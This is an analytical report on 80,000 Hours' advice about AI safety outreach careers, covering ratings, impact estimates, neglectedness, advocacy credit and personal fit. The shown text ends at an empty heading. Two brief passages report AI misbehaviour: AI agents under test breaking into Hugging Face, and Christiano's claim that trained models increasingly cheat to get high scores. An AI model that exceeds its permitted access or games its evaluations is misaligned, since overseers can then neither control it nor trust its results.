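# Communications and outreach as an AI safety career: the advice of 80,000 Hours

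## What 80,000 Hours recommends and the four kinds of work it covers

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers. Since 2025 it has concentrated on AI safety, a term it uses for any work, technical or not, that aims to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Much of its advice concerns direct work, meaning research, engineering or policy work aimed at the risk itself. For some people it instead recommends informing, recruiting or mobilising others through communications, journalism, community building or public-facing advocacy. This report calls these four kinds of work outreach.

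80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while also covering many others. In 2025 it announced that it would focus its proactive effort on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Its staff thought that AGI was plausible by 2030, that people could still influence the laws and norms around it, and that too few people were working on the risks. 80,000 Hours kept older articles on other causes online, but it set a much higher bar for new ones and more or less stopped researching careers outside AI. One commenter who objected wanted the AI programme to have its own name, because no newer project could quickly replace a careers adviser that covered every cause and had built up trust over thirteen years. 80,000 Hours replied that it was really deciding how to use its existing staff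 and website, and that the website did not convey the urgency its staff felt.

80,000 Hours is also an outreach organisation. In a strategy statement of May 2026, it listed its programmes as a website and book, a podcast, a video team that makes long documentary-style films about AI risk, one-to-one advising, and headhunting for employers. In a job advertisement that autumn, it wrote that over a million people visit its site each year and that its staff had nearly doubled since mid-2025. Its article *Communicating ideas* (Todd and Hilton, 2023) describes telling people about neglected problems as part of the organisation's own strategy. Its staff therefore know outreach at first hand when they advise on it, but they also have some reason to think well of it.

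### Four kinds of outreach

Communications is the broadest of the four kinds of work. Todd and Hilton divide it by where a person works. Content creators write, film or record, and spend years building an audience that trusts them. Organisational communicators do marketing, public relations, copywriting or design for a team that already has something to spread. The audience may be the general public or a hundred policymakers who specialise in one topic. Todd and Hilton warn against simply seeking the largest audience, because a small one with influence can matter more. They also describe several ways to address an audience. A subject expert becomes the person to ask about a narrow topic, a translator makes expert work readable for outsiders, and a mass-media presenter speaks to a general audience.

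Two listings from 2026 give an idea of the jobs. Teal's *Scriptwriter Support Roles* includes a content creation job at *AI in Context*, the 80,000 Hours video programme, for a contract writer to research, draft and revise scripts about AI safety for a general audience. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs page for the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, listed an organisational role for a remote senior communications associate in AI safety. The job involved writing, design and digital production and paid $60,000 to $80,000.

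Todd and Hilton classify journalism as content creation, but it deserves separate treatment because journalists reach readers through a news outlet. Cody Fenwick points out in 80,000 Hours' *Journalism* that an editor may assign the stories and that reporters often have no say over their own headlines. Reporters write for the outlet's readers and aim to be impartial observers, even when they choose a story for its importance. Fenwick cites readership figures from Kelsey Piper, who was writing for Vox in 2019. A median story drew between 15,000 and 20,000 readers, a very successful one drew 100,000, and some drew as few as 2,000. The obvious job is reporting on AI, and one way into it is the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains writers in AI journalism and pays them a stipend while they work in a professional newsroom.

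Community building happens person to person. It is part of fieldbuilding, which Aaron Gertler defines in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* as developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety. Fieldbuilding also includes grantmaking, research management and running shared offices, none of which is outreach. The outreach part consists of courses, fellowships, events, university groups and careers advice, all for people who are new to the field or might join it. Its result is harder to point to than an article or a film, because it is someone else's decision to take up the work. Gertler describes, for example, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours who might speak to a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer in a single day. Many people do community building part-time. Todd and Hilton describe a Stanford student, Kuhan, who found no group on campus devoted to existential risks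 (those that threaten humanity's survival or its future) and started one, which now runs courses and conferences.

Advocates try to bring about a particular decision. An expert whom Matt Beard interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* described this as being "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take". Beard describes advocates who meet lawmakers or company staff directly, build coalitions of organisations, mobilise grassroots supporters, or shape public perceptions. Only the last two kinds of work face the public. Lobbying over the text of a bill is closer to direct policy work, though the same organisation may well do both. Beard gives the 2025 defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation as an example of mobilisation. Child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups all opposed the moratorium. Advocates can also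 target companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an index that scores AI companies on their safety practices. A typical public-facing job is organising director, who recruits and manages volunteers, plans protests or call-in campaigns, and builds email lists and local chapters.

These kinds of work overlap. Todd and Hilton, for example, would call the scriptwriter's job at *AI in Context* content creation. Gertler names *AI in Context* as a fieldbuilding project, since such videos are often a person's first introduction to AI safety. Beard's description of shaping public perceptions also fits the job, and Beard says that this part of advocacy overlaps with communicating ideas. The category matters because 80,000 Hours does not rate all of its pages alike.

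### How 80,000 Hours rates them

Career reviews on the site carry a rating and a note on how thoroughly the staff investigated the path.

| Kind of work | Page that covers it | Author and date | Investigation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | *Communicating ideas* (a skill profile for all causes) | Todd and Hilton, 2023 | Not given | None |
| Journalism | *Journalism* | Fenwick, 2022, updated 2023 | Medium-depth | Sometimes recommended |
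| Community building | *AI safety fieldbuilding* | Gertler, April 2026 | In-depth | Recommended |
| Public-facing advocacy | *AI safety advocacy* | Beard, May 2026 | In-depth | Sometimes recommended |

The two ratings differ in how good a person's fit has to be. "Recommended" means that the path may be the best way to have a social impact for someone well suited to it. "Sometimes recommended" means that it will be the highest-impact option for some people, if their fit is especially good. 80,000 Hours investigated advocacy in the same depth as fieldbuilding, so advocacy's lower rating doesn't reflect a lack of study.

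I would be wrong to read the top rating as a verdict on community building alone.

The rating applies to fieldbuilding as a whole, from student groups to grantmaking, and Gertler said on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was a "gigantic category" which the review could not fully cover. A student organiser and a grant officer have little in common day to day, so the rating is less informative about either job than it seems. Gertler also places 80,000 Hours itself in this category, along with its podcast and videos. A reader may fairly want outside evidence before relying on the rating, though this overlap does not make it wrong. 80,000 Hours recommends the scriptwriter's job as fieldbuilding, sometimes recommends it as advocacy, and does not rate it as communications.

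80,000 Hours' general advice on communications is about three years older than its advice on AI safety careers, and is meant for every cause. Two of Todd and Hilton's seven examples of what communicators can achieve concern AI; the others include nuclear security, pandemics and climate technology. Fenwick's review lists AI with nuclear war and the decline of liberal democracy among the threats that deserve more coverage, and its American employment figures are from 2021. Advice about craft, such as publishing a lot, learning who the audience is and finding a suitable medium, probably stays useful for a long time. The 2026 reviews are a better guide to where the openings are and what an audience has yet to hear about AI, because advice on those subjects goes out of date quickly. However, they contain little about how to write an article or make a film.

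As of early December 2026, 80,000 Hours had not published a dedicated review of AI communications, which would close the gap. In late August, its full list of career reviews had pages on AI safety fieldbuilding and AI safety advocacy, but only an older, general page on communications, called *Public communication*. In mid-September, the menu on *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed nine AI-focused paths, but communications was not among them, and journalism appeared further down under "Other top paths". By then grantmaking, which Gertler had treated in April as one example of fieldbuilding, had its own review. The 2025 decision to drop other causes cannot explain the omission, because a review of AI communications would fit the new focus.

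### The change of emphasis during 2026

80,000 Hours' advice changed sooner in its shorter posts than in its career reviews. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026, is based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Kidd's list of shortages includes research managers, executives, mid-career professionals, people willing to do support work, and "founders, field-builders, and communicators". The explanation under that last heading is almost entirely about founding organisations and the money available for them, especially in for-profit interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and security, and it does not describe what the missing communicators would do. The post is weak evidence of demand for writers because it reports one well-placed person's view of the technical side of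 the field, though the post's author found that view consistent with what other leaders were telling 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*, from the spring, addresses writers more directly. Its author, Avital, was a writer and researcher who had assumed that AI safety needed only technical talent and money, and who went to graduate school for medieval history instead. Getting to know people in the field changed Avital's mind. Technical organisations also have to hire, run events, raise money and explain their ideas to outsiders, and Avital had met people who left technical roles for communications, policy, fieldbuilding or operations because they thought that work was needed more. Avital suggests that a great writer could take a role communicating ideas, for which the 2023 profile had already given detailed guidance.

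In May, Qureshi, a host of the podcast, summarised an interview with Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, under the heading "You don't need to be technical to help". Todd's reason was that AI risk is broader than the problem of aligning AI systems with human intentions. He compared AI risk to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

By November the emphasis had shifted again, towards public pressure. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, another of the podcast's hosts, argued that holding the leading companies to account is a legitimate and underrated career path. He asked for investigators to uncover misconduct, experts to explain the facts to journalists and politicians, and campaigners and social media specialists to direct public attention. Later that month, in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) addressed people who cannot change jobs. He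 argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet rank it among their most important concerns, and that politicians would respond if they did.

These are one host's arguments, not career reviews, and they came about half a year after Beard gave advocacy the lower of the two ratings. How far 80,000 Hours can follow them depends partly on the law. When it advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer that autumn, it said that some of its most ambitious plans depended on how much policy-related work a UK charity may take on.

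## Deciding whether outreach does more good than direct work

80,000 Hours gives three reasons to think that outreach can do more good than direct work. Someone who recruits or persuades others can bring about more work than they could do alone. Few people with the right skills choose outreach, so each additional person matters more. And talent is often "heavy-tailed", meaning the best people achieve far more than typical ones. All of this depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a particular person or project. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so estimates of this impact rely heavily on guesses.

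Gertler applies the heavy tail to the people fieldbuilders recruit. AI companies can offer top staff millions of dollars and safety organisations cannot, so persuading one exceptional person to join is worth a lot. But outreach workers' results vary widely too. Gertler writes that a university group can drastically increase the number of students who enter the field, but can easily fall apart without strong organisers. Suppose that one project in twenty brings 100 people into the field and the other nineteen bring one each. The average is about six people per project, yet almost every founder recruits only one. Someone starting a single project therefore can't plan on the average, though a funder who backs all twenty can.

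### The BlueDot estimate

80,000 Hours illustrates the multiplier argument with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. It then supposes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field. On that assumption, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven team members.

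Nobody measured the 10%. 80,000 Hours offers it as a cautious guess, and the result rises and falls in step with it.

| Assumed effect of the courses | Careers due to BlueDot | Careers per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 2% | 20 | 3 |
| 0.7% | 7 | 1 |

Adding three careers for each one spent on outreach still looks worthwhile. However, most of those careers have only just begun, while the staff have already put in their time. Suppose that seven people worked at BlueDot for five years, a total of 35 years of work, and that its alumni have so far spent two years each in their jobs. BlueDot has then added 200 years of work if its effect is 10%, but only 40 if its effect is 2%. Since 40 years is barely more than the staff put in, the case for outreach would then depend on how long the alumni stay.

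In a footnote, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the real calculation is more complicated. Future alumni and current alumni who find jobs later would raise the figure. Alumni leaving the field would lower it, as would giving some of the credit to people outside the staff, such as course facilitators. 80,000 Hours still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. Any former staff also deserve some of the credit. The calculation also needs an estimate of what the seven would otherwise have done, because people who can run a fast-growing organisation might have been unusually good researchers or officials.

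Competition for jobs could matter more than any of these corrections. Some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants. If a BlueDot graduate takes a job that someone else would have done nearly as well, the gain is the difference between their contributions rather than a whole career. 80,000 Hours says the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often significant, especially for senior roles. That is probably less true of entry-level jobs, which many people will be looking for straight after a course.

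The figure of 1,000 is a little odd, because 80,000 Hours estimates that over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing AI risk in 2025. Unless the field has grown very quickly since then, either most people in it have taken a BlueDot course or the BlueDot figure covers a wider range of jobs. A multiplier of two or three is easier to defend than one of 14.

The other main piece of evidence is a survey of several hundred people who work in AI safety, conducted by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. More than 60% counted a particular fieldbuilding project among the most important influences on their choice of career. But the sample left out anyone who took a course and then did something else, and people who called a project important might have entered the field without it. Suppose 600 people in a field of 1,000 credit a project. The survey results would be the same whether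 half of them needed it to enter the field, in which case fieldbuilding accounts for 300 careers, or only one in ten did, in which case it accounts for 60.

Coefficient Giving also has a stake in the result, because it funds the kind of work it was checking. For example, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* names it as a backer of Tarbell, the journalism programme that 80,000 Hours lists as fieldbuilding. Even so, the respondents may well have answered accurately.

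### Whether outreach is still neglected

Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with around 300 fellows of all other kinds, presumably including people heading for policy or operations. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job it was advertising at the same time to help run the fellowship. Leaders across the field told 80,000 Hours that many people in direct roles should be doing fieldbuilding instead. Employers who can't fill their posts know about the shortage first-hand, but they also have a reason to want more applicants.

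80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders identified advocacy as the most under-resourced subfield relative to its importance. The description fits a February 2026 poll of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event for leaders in the field. The organisers asked them to pick up to three of 14 subfields to which it was most important to direct "significantly more resources". Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked near the top. Only 15% of the 58 respondents chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth. The poll is a useful record of what one well-connected group thinks, but a poor guide to where a particular person would do most good, because the organisers chose whom to invite and asked about resources for whole subfields. In a scan of 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens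 also judged that communication and advocacy for putting policies into practice were both neglected.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated from websites and LinkedIn profiles that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or between three and four researchers for every advocate. The estimate excludes technical research and fieldbuilding, and it depends on quick judgements about job titles. Green-Lowe kept the underlying list private, and left out the ten people at the Center for AI Policy because the group was running out of money. Including them lowers the ratio to about three researchers per advocate.

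Green-Lowe argues that a different ratio of researchers to advocates would be better. A surveyor makes every builder on a site a little more productive, so one surveyor is a great help to a thousand builders but almost no help to two. In this analogy, researchers are the surveyors and advocates are the builders, because only advocates can get a law passed. The same reasoning limits the multiplier that 80,000 Hours describes, since a recruiter adds little unless enough people end up doing direct work. But who counts as a builder depends on what is missing, and if nobody yet knows which law would make AI safe, the builders are the researchers.

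Most of these counts predate the events that made AI a prominent public issue. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a public warning. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that over 100 million people read the post within a day. Later that year, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three nights of lectures on the danger, which 80,000 Hours summarises in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). The same piece includes Wiblin's estimate that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth biggest driver" of the backlash that gave Democrats a large win in the midterm elections.

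General warnings about AI are therefore no longer scarce, so there is less reason to add another. People who can connect public concern to a particular decision may be more useful than before, because the public is now more concerned. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model brought a brief period of attention but that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks. Its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of work, tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

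Some direct work has just as few people doing it. Tom Milton, who runs a hardware lab, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on ways to verify how AI chips are being used. Green-Lowe counted more advocates than that in the United States alone. Yet the United States and China would need such verification for an agreement to slow down AI development. Neglectedness is a good reason to consider outreach, but it doesn't make outreach better than every kind of direct work.

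### Sharing the credit for SB-53

The effects of advocacy are harder to measure than those of a course. California's SB-53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report catastrophic incidents to the government and protect whistleblowers. 80,000 Hours writes that advocates "played a crucial role" in such laws, but by its own account several other people did too.

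State senator Scott Wiener introduced a more ambitious bill, SB-1047, in February 2024. It would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for some kinds of harm. The legislature passed it against fierce industry opposition, with help from advocacy groups such as Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then appointed a panel, whose recommendations for transparency and whistleblower protections gave Wiener a template for another attempt. Wiener's office and the advocacy groups had a placeholder bill ready by January 2025. To keep it moving, Wiener's team limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for third-party audits. The Governor's office was largely uninvolved until August, when it brokered the final terms.

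The bill might well have died without the advocates, but it might also have died without Wiener, the panel or Newsom's change of mind. If a law needs all four parties, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole law, so adding up their impacts counts the law four times. The total can also be too low. If either of two advocacy groups could have done the job alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero even though the bill needed one of them. Dividing the credit into shares avoids both problems, but a share of past credit doesn't measure what one more advocate would add. Career changes can also be counted more than once, since a researcher who took a BlueDot course, spoke to an adviser at 80,000 Hours and then joined MATS could appear in the results of all three.

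Judgments about outreach also depend on when they are made. In late 2024, an evaluator would have recorded SB-1047 as a defeat. A year later, much of the coalition and policy work behind it had carried over into SB-53 and made its quick passage possible. Counting activities helps only a little in judging impact. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and won changes to three draft bills before it closed for lack of money, but one of its staff concluded that its impact was unknown.

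### What audience figures show

Most of the numbers on mass outreach measure reach. The 100 million people who read Coxon's post did not all believe it, and some of them probably remember it as a stunt. 80,000 Hours has a figure that is closer to an outcome. It wrote in a job advertisement that thousands of people have changed their careers because of its work. With more than a million visitors a year, that means fewer than one visitor in a hundred changed career, and the organisation itself judged that its work was the cause.

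Outreach can be worth a lot even if only a small share of viewers change careers. For example, a hypothetical video might cost $100,000 and get a million views, or ten cents per view. If one viewer in 10,000 goes on to work in AI safety because of it, the video produces 100 careers at $1,000 each, which few other projects could match. If one in a million does, it produces one career for $100,000. The view count and cost per view are the same either way, so they aren't enough to tell whether the video was worth making.

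View counts also don't show who watched. 80,000 Hours points out that legislative staff and employees of AI companies spend a lot of time on Twitter and Substack, so a post with a small audience may reach people who make decisions. A producer could get better evidence than view counts by showing a video to a random half of a group, then asking the whole group some weeks later how much the issue matters to them and what they have done about it.

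### Doubts about growing the field

If growing the field has done harm, a large multiplier increases that harm. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think AI safety work sped up AI progress by highlighting how much money there was in AI, or slowed political coordination by tying the subject to liberal politics.

A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, robo (2024), made a related complaint in *robo's Shortform*. People who feared dangerous AI, robo argued, spent the decade to 2023 learning how to build AI and looked down on the obvious step of asking governments to forbid it. Training more researchers could repeat the mistake. One respondent to the summit poll wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies, but did not object to this as long as the field did other things too.

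80,000 Hours replies that anyone who considers most AI safety work harmful has a valid reason to avoid fieldbuilding, but could also support the specific work they think is beneficial, as many critics of the mainstream already do. This is a fair answer for someone who mentors five people and knows where they will work, but it is less helpful to the organiser of an open course with thousands of students. In a later essay for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin urged everyone who works at an AI company to reassess whether their role is their best opportunity, partly because helping to advance AI capabilities "looks worse than before". Some graduates whom fieldbuilders count as successes may be among those employees.

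The evidence on partisanship was fairly reassuring in the spring. 80,000 Hours cites a Washington Post poll in which 51% of voters trusted neither party to handle AI, while 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. Members of both parties had also sponsored AI safety bills in Congress. A Democratic victory in which AI played some part could change this.

Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, worries more about organisation than party. He grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. But Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before joining either OpenAI or Anthropic, and Goertzel describes the resignation as part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by that network. The article is openly hostile, and Coxon's links to the network do not make the warning false. Still, the article illustrates how a very successful message leads people to ask who arranged it,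 a drawback that audience figures don't measure.

Other sceptics think research is the main constraint. In the *Expert Survey* (2025) of priorities in AI reliability and security, 52 of 53 specialists identified at least one technical research direction as both important and tractable. So there is plenty of useful research left to do, although nobody asked the specialists to compare it with outreach. Christiano's lectures offer better support for this view. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that none of the available fixes can yet be relied on. Publicity will not produce a reliable fix. But Christiano also thinks the world should probably slow down now, which researchers cannot bring about by themselves.

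### The case for much more public pressure

robo's answer was to prepare for the day when 40% of people believe that AI could really take over. Almost every LessWrong post analysed AI, robo wrote, and almost none worked out what people and governments should do with broad public support. Part of that is a job for campaigners, but much of it is direct policy work, because a campaign needs something specific to ask for.

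Wiblin believes that public support is now largely there, and that the public could have a bigger effect than the AI companies themselves if people cared enough. Wiblin argues that a government that made the issue its top priority could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the necessary machines come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings at known locations. This is a good argument that governments have the means, but it leaves open how much one more communicator would do to make the issue a higher priority. Wiblin also expects future AI incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern regardless of who is campaigning.

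In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure on AI companies can work because many of their staff want to do the right thing and will listen to reasons, and because the companies compete so hard for talent that they need to look like the good guys. Wiblin thinks efforts to hold them to account have achieved an impressive amount given how little work has gone into them, and expects quick public and expert outrage to matter more as events speed up.

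The results in Beard's advocacy review are more mixed. In 2018, over 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that halted the company's use of AI for military targeting, but 80,000 Hours adds that Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's staff pressed for stronger language against domestic surveillance, but experts found that the company's agreement still left the government considerable leeway. The effects of pressure lasted better where an official could enforce them. When OpenAI set out to become a for-profit company, advocacy groups briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then imposed several legal controls.

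Legislation would bind companies even more firmly, but Wiblin does not expect a strong federal law soon. The president could veto one, and tough rules lack the two-thirds support in each chamber (67 senators and 290 representatives) needed to override a veto. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Wiblin thinks that meaningfully slowing the race will probably take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in, and that governments' response will depend on the proposals already available. Advocates can prepare lawmakers and the public for that moment, but someone also has to do the direct work of writing the proposals.

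## Choosing a role that fits

A campaign needs people to write proposals and people to win support for them, and many newcomers could do either. The job a newcomer would do best may not be the right one to take, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task when they are better at it, relative to another task, than other people are, even if they are not the best at it outright.

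Suppose an organisation has one research post and one communications post, and Ana and Ben will fill them. The table gives the value each person would produce in each post.

| | Research | Communications |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Suppose Ana is a better researcher than Ben, and better at research than at communications. She should still do communications and leave research to Ben if that raises their combined output. With Ana in research and Ben in communications, they produce 12 units. If they swap, Ana produces 2 fewer units and Ben produces 4 more, for a total of 14.

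This only works because there are two fixed posts. If the organisation could hire two researchers, and the second was as useful as the first, both should do research and together produce 16. More realistically, the second researcher would be less useful because the first would already have taken the best projects. Splitting the roles is then better only if Ben's research loses more than a third of its value.

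Ana also needs to know what Ben will do. If Ben insists on communications, Ana should take the research post, since nobody needs a second communicator. And the estimates have to be fairly accurate. If Ana's work in communications is worth 6 rather than 8, the two arrangements are equally valuable, and hardly anyone can predict the value of a career to within 25%.

In *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (80,000 Hours, 2018), Todd works through a similar example and concludes that comparative advantage matters when a community is coordinating closely to fill a limited number of positions. Otherwise, Todd argues, people should do whatever seems to have the highest impact, given what everyone else is doing. Todd suggests starting from the job in which you would do most good on your own, then adjusting if you learn something about the other candidates. At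 the time, skills in software engineering, mathematics and philosophy seemed fairly common in the effective altruism community, while arts and humanities skills seemed fairly uncommon. Todd was unsure about much of this, and noted that comparative advantage might matter less in a large population, where one more researcher barely changes the value of the next. So the reasoning probably suits three friends starting a project better than a newcomer choosing between careers.

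A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism is more sceptical, arguing in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* that two people rarely face the same two jobs, that applicants seldom know who else is applying, and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. The recruiter would rather people applied and let the employer compare candidates. One software engineer replied that their applications for engineering jobs had mostly failed, while their entries to writing contests kept winning small prizes. Such results are better evidence of comparative advantage than most people can get by thinking. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking hiring managers how much better you would be than the next candidate, and what that person would do instead, though not every employer will answer frankly.

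### Signs of fit

Almost everyone finds writing difficult, so struggling with it is not a bad sign. For communications, 80,000 Hours looks for people who can work at it for a few hours a day and finish something, and whose audience finds the result clear. It also helps to read or watch a lot in the same medium. Good social skills are useful, but an awkward person can still be an excellent blogger.

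The profile covers every cause, so it sets no standard for knowledge of AI. Probably Good, another careers advice organisation, suggests that people who want to work on a particular problem learn the subject while developing their communication skills. This makes sense for AI, because writers who can't judge technical claims may spread bad ones.

A communications practitioner in the effective altruism movement would add three aptitudes to the profile. The first is translating between groups, such as researchers and the public, which 80,000 Hours mentions as an approach. The second is taking care with other people's ideas, for example by checking the figures before posting about a study. The third is enjoying a supporting role, because editors and ghostwriters get little public credit. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, considers it a good sign if you are motivated by people seeing your work. Both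 can be right, since someone who wants a byline will probably be happier as a content creator than on an organisation's communications team.

Journalists have to work fast. In 2019, Kelsey Piper sent an editor at Vox about three story ideas on most days and published around four stories a week. 80,000 Hours warns of constant deadlines, work at night and at weekends, and low pay (the median American journalist earned $48,370 in 2021). Reporters don't need technical expertise, but they need to understand the field well enough to weigh complicated claims, or they will repeat the hype. 80,000 Hours thinks people with relevant technical skills usually have better options outside journalism. That advice dates from 2022, and a reporter who can find flaws in an AI company's safety tests may now be valuable enough to be an exception.

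For community building, 80,000 Hours quotes a former student organiser, Jake McKinnon: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." Versatility matters because the organisations are small and change direction often. Many people would claim to be versatile, though, so a record of mentoring is probably a safer guide. Good mentors listen, give different advice to different people and encourage them to aim higher. 80,000 Hours considers sincere commitment to AI safety the most common trait of all, since organisers have to inspire it in others and may never see the full results of their work. Organisers need to know the basics of the subject, and they need deeper knowledge to design a curriculum or manage researchers. Technical skill also helps them win over technical people.

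A good advocate can predict how an audience will react and knows when to stop explaining. 80,000 Hours also looks for pragmatism, because advocates work with people who disagree with them and often settle for small gains. It looks for resilience too, because powerful opponents may try to intimidate them. The work probably doesn't suit anyone who would hate tailoring a message to its audience. Advocates should follow AI politics closely and be familiar with AI safety, but some told 80,000 Hours that candidates overestimate how much deep expertise they need. Experience in a legislature may be more valuable, because employers like to hire people who have been lobbied themselves.

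### Progress after two to four years

People who have started creating content can compare themselves with benchmarks that 80,000 Hours published in 2023. It called them "extremely rough guides" to what might be promising after two to four years.

| Medium | Promising result |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Often 100,000 views per video |
| TikTok | Often 100,000 likes per video |
| Podcast | Over 1,000 subscribers and 3,000 downloads for a typical episode |
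| Newsletter | Over 5,000 subscribers |
| Twitter | 10,000 followers |
| Mainstream media | Pieces in more than two major outlets |

80,000 Hours does not say how it chose these numbers or how many people who miss them succeed later. AI has also made content much easier to produce since 2023, so competition for attention has probably grown.

A bigger problem is that the benchmarks measure reach rather than influence. A newsletter read by all hundred policymakers who specialise in a topic would have only 2% of the recommended subscribers. Its writer would learn more from whether officials reply, ask for a briefing or use its arguments in their own work.

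The other kinds of outreach have no equivalent figures. Community builders can survey the people on a course and improve the next one, so they may find out within months whether they are good at the work, while advocates usually wait much longer.

### Pay, prospects and the choice of employer

Experience in fieldbuilding counts for less outside AI safety. 80,000 Hours points out that most people understand what an expert in a senator's office does, but not why it matters that someone organised an AI policy fellowship. Fieldbuilders also tend to work across many topics without going deep into any, and have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. But they meet a lot of people, and they can rise quickly if their project grows.

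These drawbacks are smaller for communicators, who can show employers their published work and use their marketing or public relations skills almost anywhere. Journalists can move into research, policy or advocacy, although a controversial article may affect their careers for years.

80,000 Hours finds that people generally move more easily from direct work into fieldbuilding than back, and from government into advocacy than the reverse. This could change Ana's decision. Taking the communications post adds 2 units a year to what Ana and Ben produce together, or 6 units over three years. If Ana then returns to research and produces 7 units a year instead of 10, the loss cancels that gain after two years. Someone who is undecided therefore has a reason to try direct work first, unless the outreach job is unusually good or urgent.

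The median technical job also pays more than the median fieldbuilding job, though 80,000 Hours does not say by how much. Pay within outreach varies a lot. The Center for AI Safety advertised its *Communications Lead (Research)* job at $110,000 to $180,000, roughly double the range for the senior associate's job on the Effective Altruism board.

A communicator's employer affects their impact even more than it affects their pay. Probably Good describes communications staff as multipliers of an organisation's impact, and concludes that choosing the right organisation may matter more for them than for people in other careers. Suppose a brilliant communicator doubles the impact of an organisation that produces 10 units, while an ordinary communicator adds 20% to the impact of one that produces 100. The brilliant communicator adds 10 units and the ordinary one adds 20. If an organisation's work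 is useless, publicising it is useless too. Ana's 8 units in communications therefore depend partly on her employer.

### Whether AI will take over the work

80,000 Hours argues that the social and entrepreneurial skills people learn in fieldbuilding are hard to automate, and that AI will probably make them more valuable. Similar predictions have been wrong before. According to *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, experts in 2017 expected social skills and creativity to be the hardest to automate. People now use AI for therapy, and most readers can't tell its poems from human ones.

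80,000 Hours now gives more specific reasons why skills such as founding a community may keep their value as AI improves. AI companies improve their models partly by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. Founding a community has no agreed right answer, and it may take years to find out whether it worked. People may also want a human to take responsibility for important decisions. But 80,000 Hours expects AI to get better at long and messy tasks, so these skills may keep their value for longer than others rather than indefinitely.

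A preference for humans also does not guarantee anyone a job. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* gives the example of weddings, where most people would prefer a live musician but end up playing a recording because it is so much cheaper. Similarly, a student might prefer a human careers adviser but still ask a chatbot.

The argument only partly extends to writing and video. 80,000 Hours says many cases of writing and copyediting have an uncertain future, but lists "communications and taste" among the skills likely to become more valuable. When anyone can produce a competent article or clip, few people know what is worth making or have an audience that trusts them. Someone who mainly summarises research papers is therefore in a weaker position than a presenter with a loyal following or a reporter with exclusive sources. Employers outside AI safety have begun to adjust. *The skills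 you need to work in globaldev communications* (Lane, 2026) lists strong judgement in using AI among the skills that communications teams in global development require.

Cheaper content could create jobs for a while. In the interview that Qureshi summarised, Todd imagines a marketer who costs $50,000 but brings in $30,000, so isn't worth hiring. If AI helps the marketer bring in $60,000, the job becomes worthwhile. The same might be true of a small nonprofit's first communications post. Junior staff have more to worry about, because 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that AI will automate entry-level office jobs first. Many writers also learn to recognise good work in those jobs.

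### Advice to aspiring researchers

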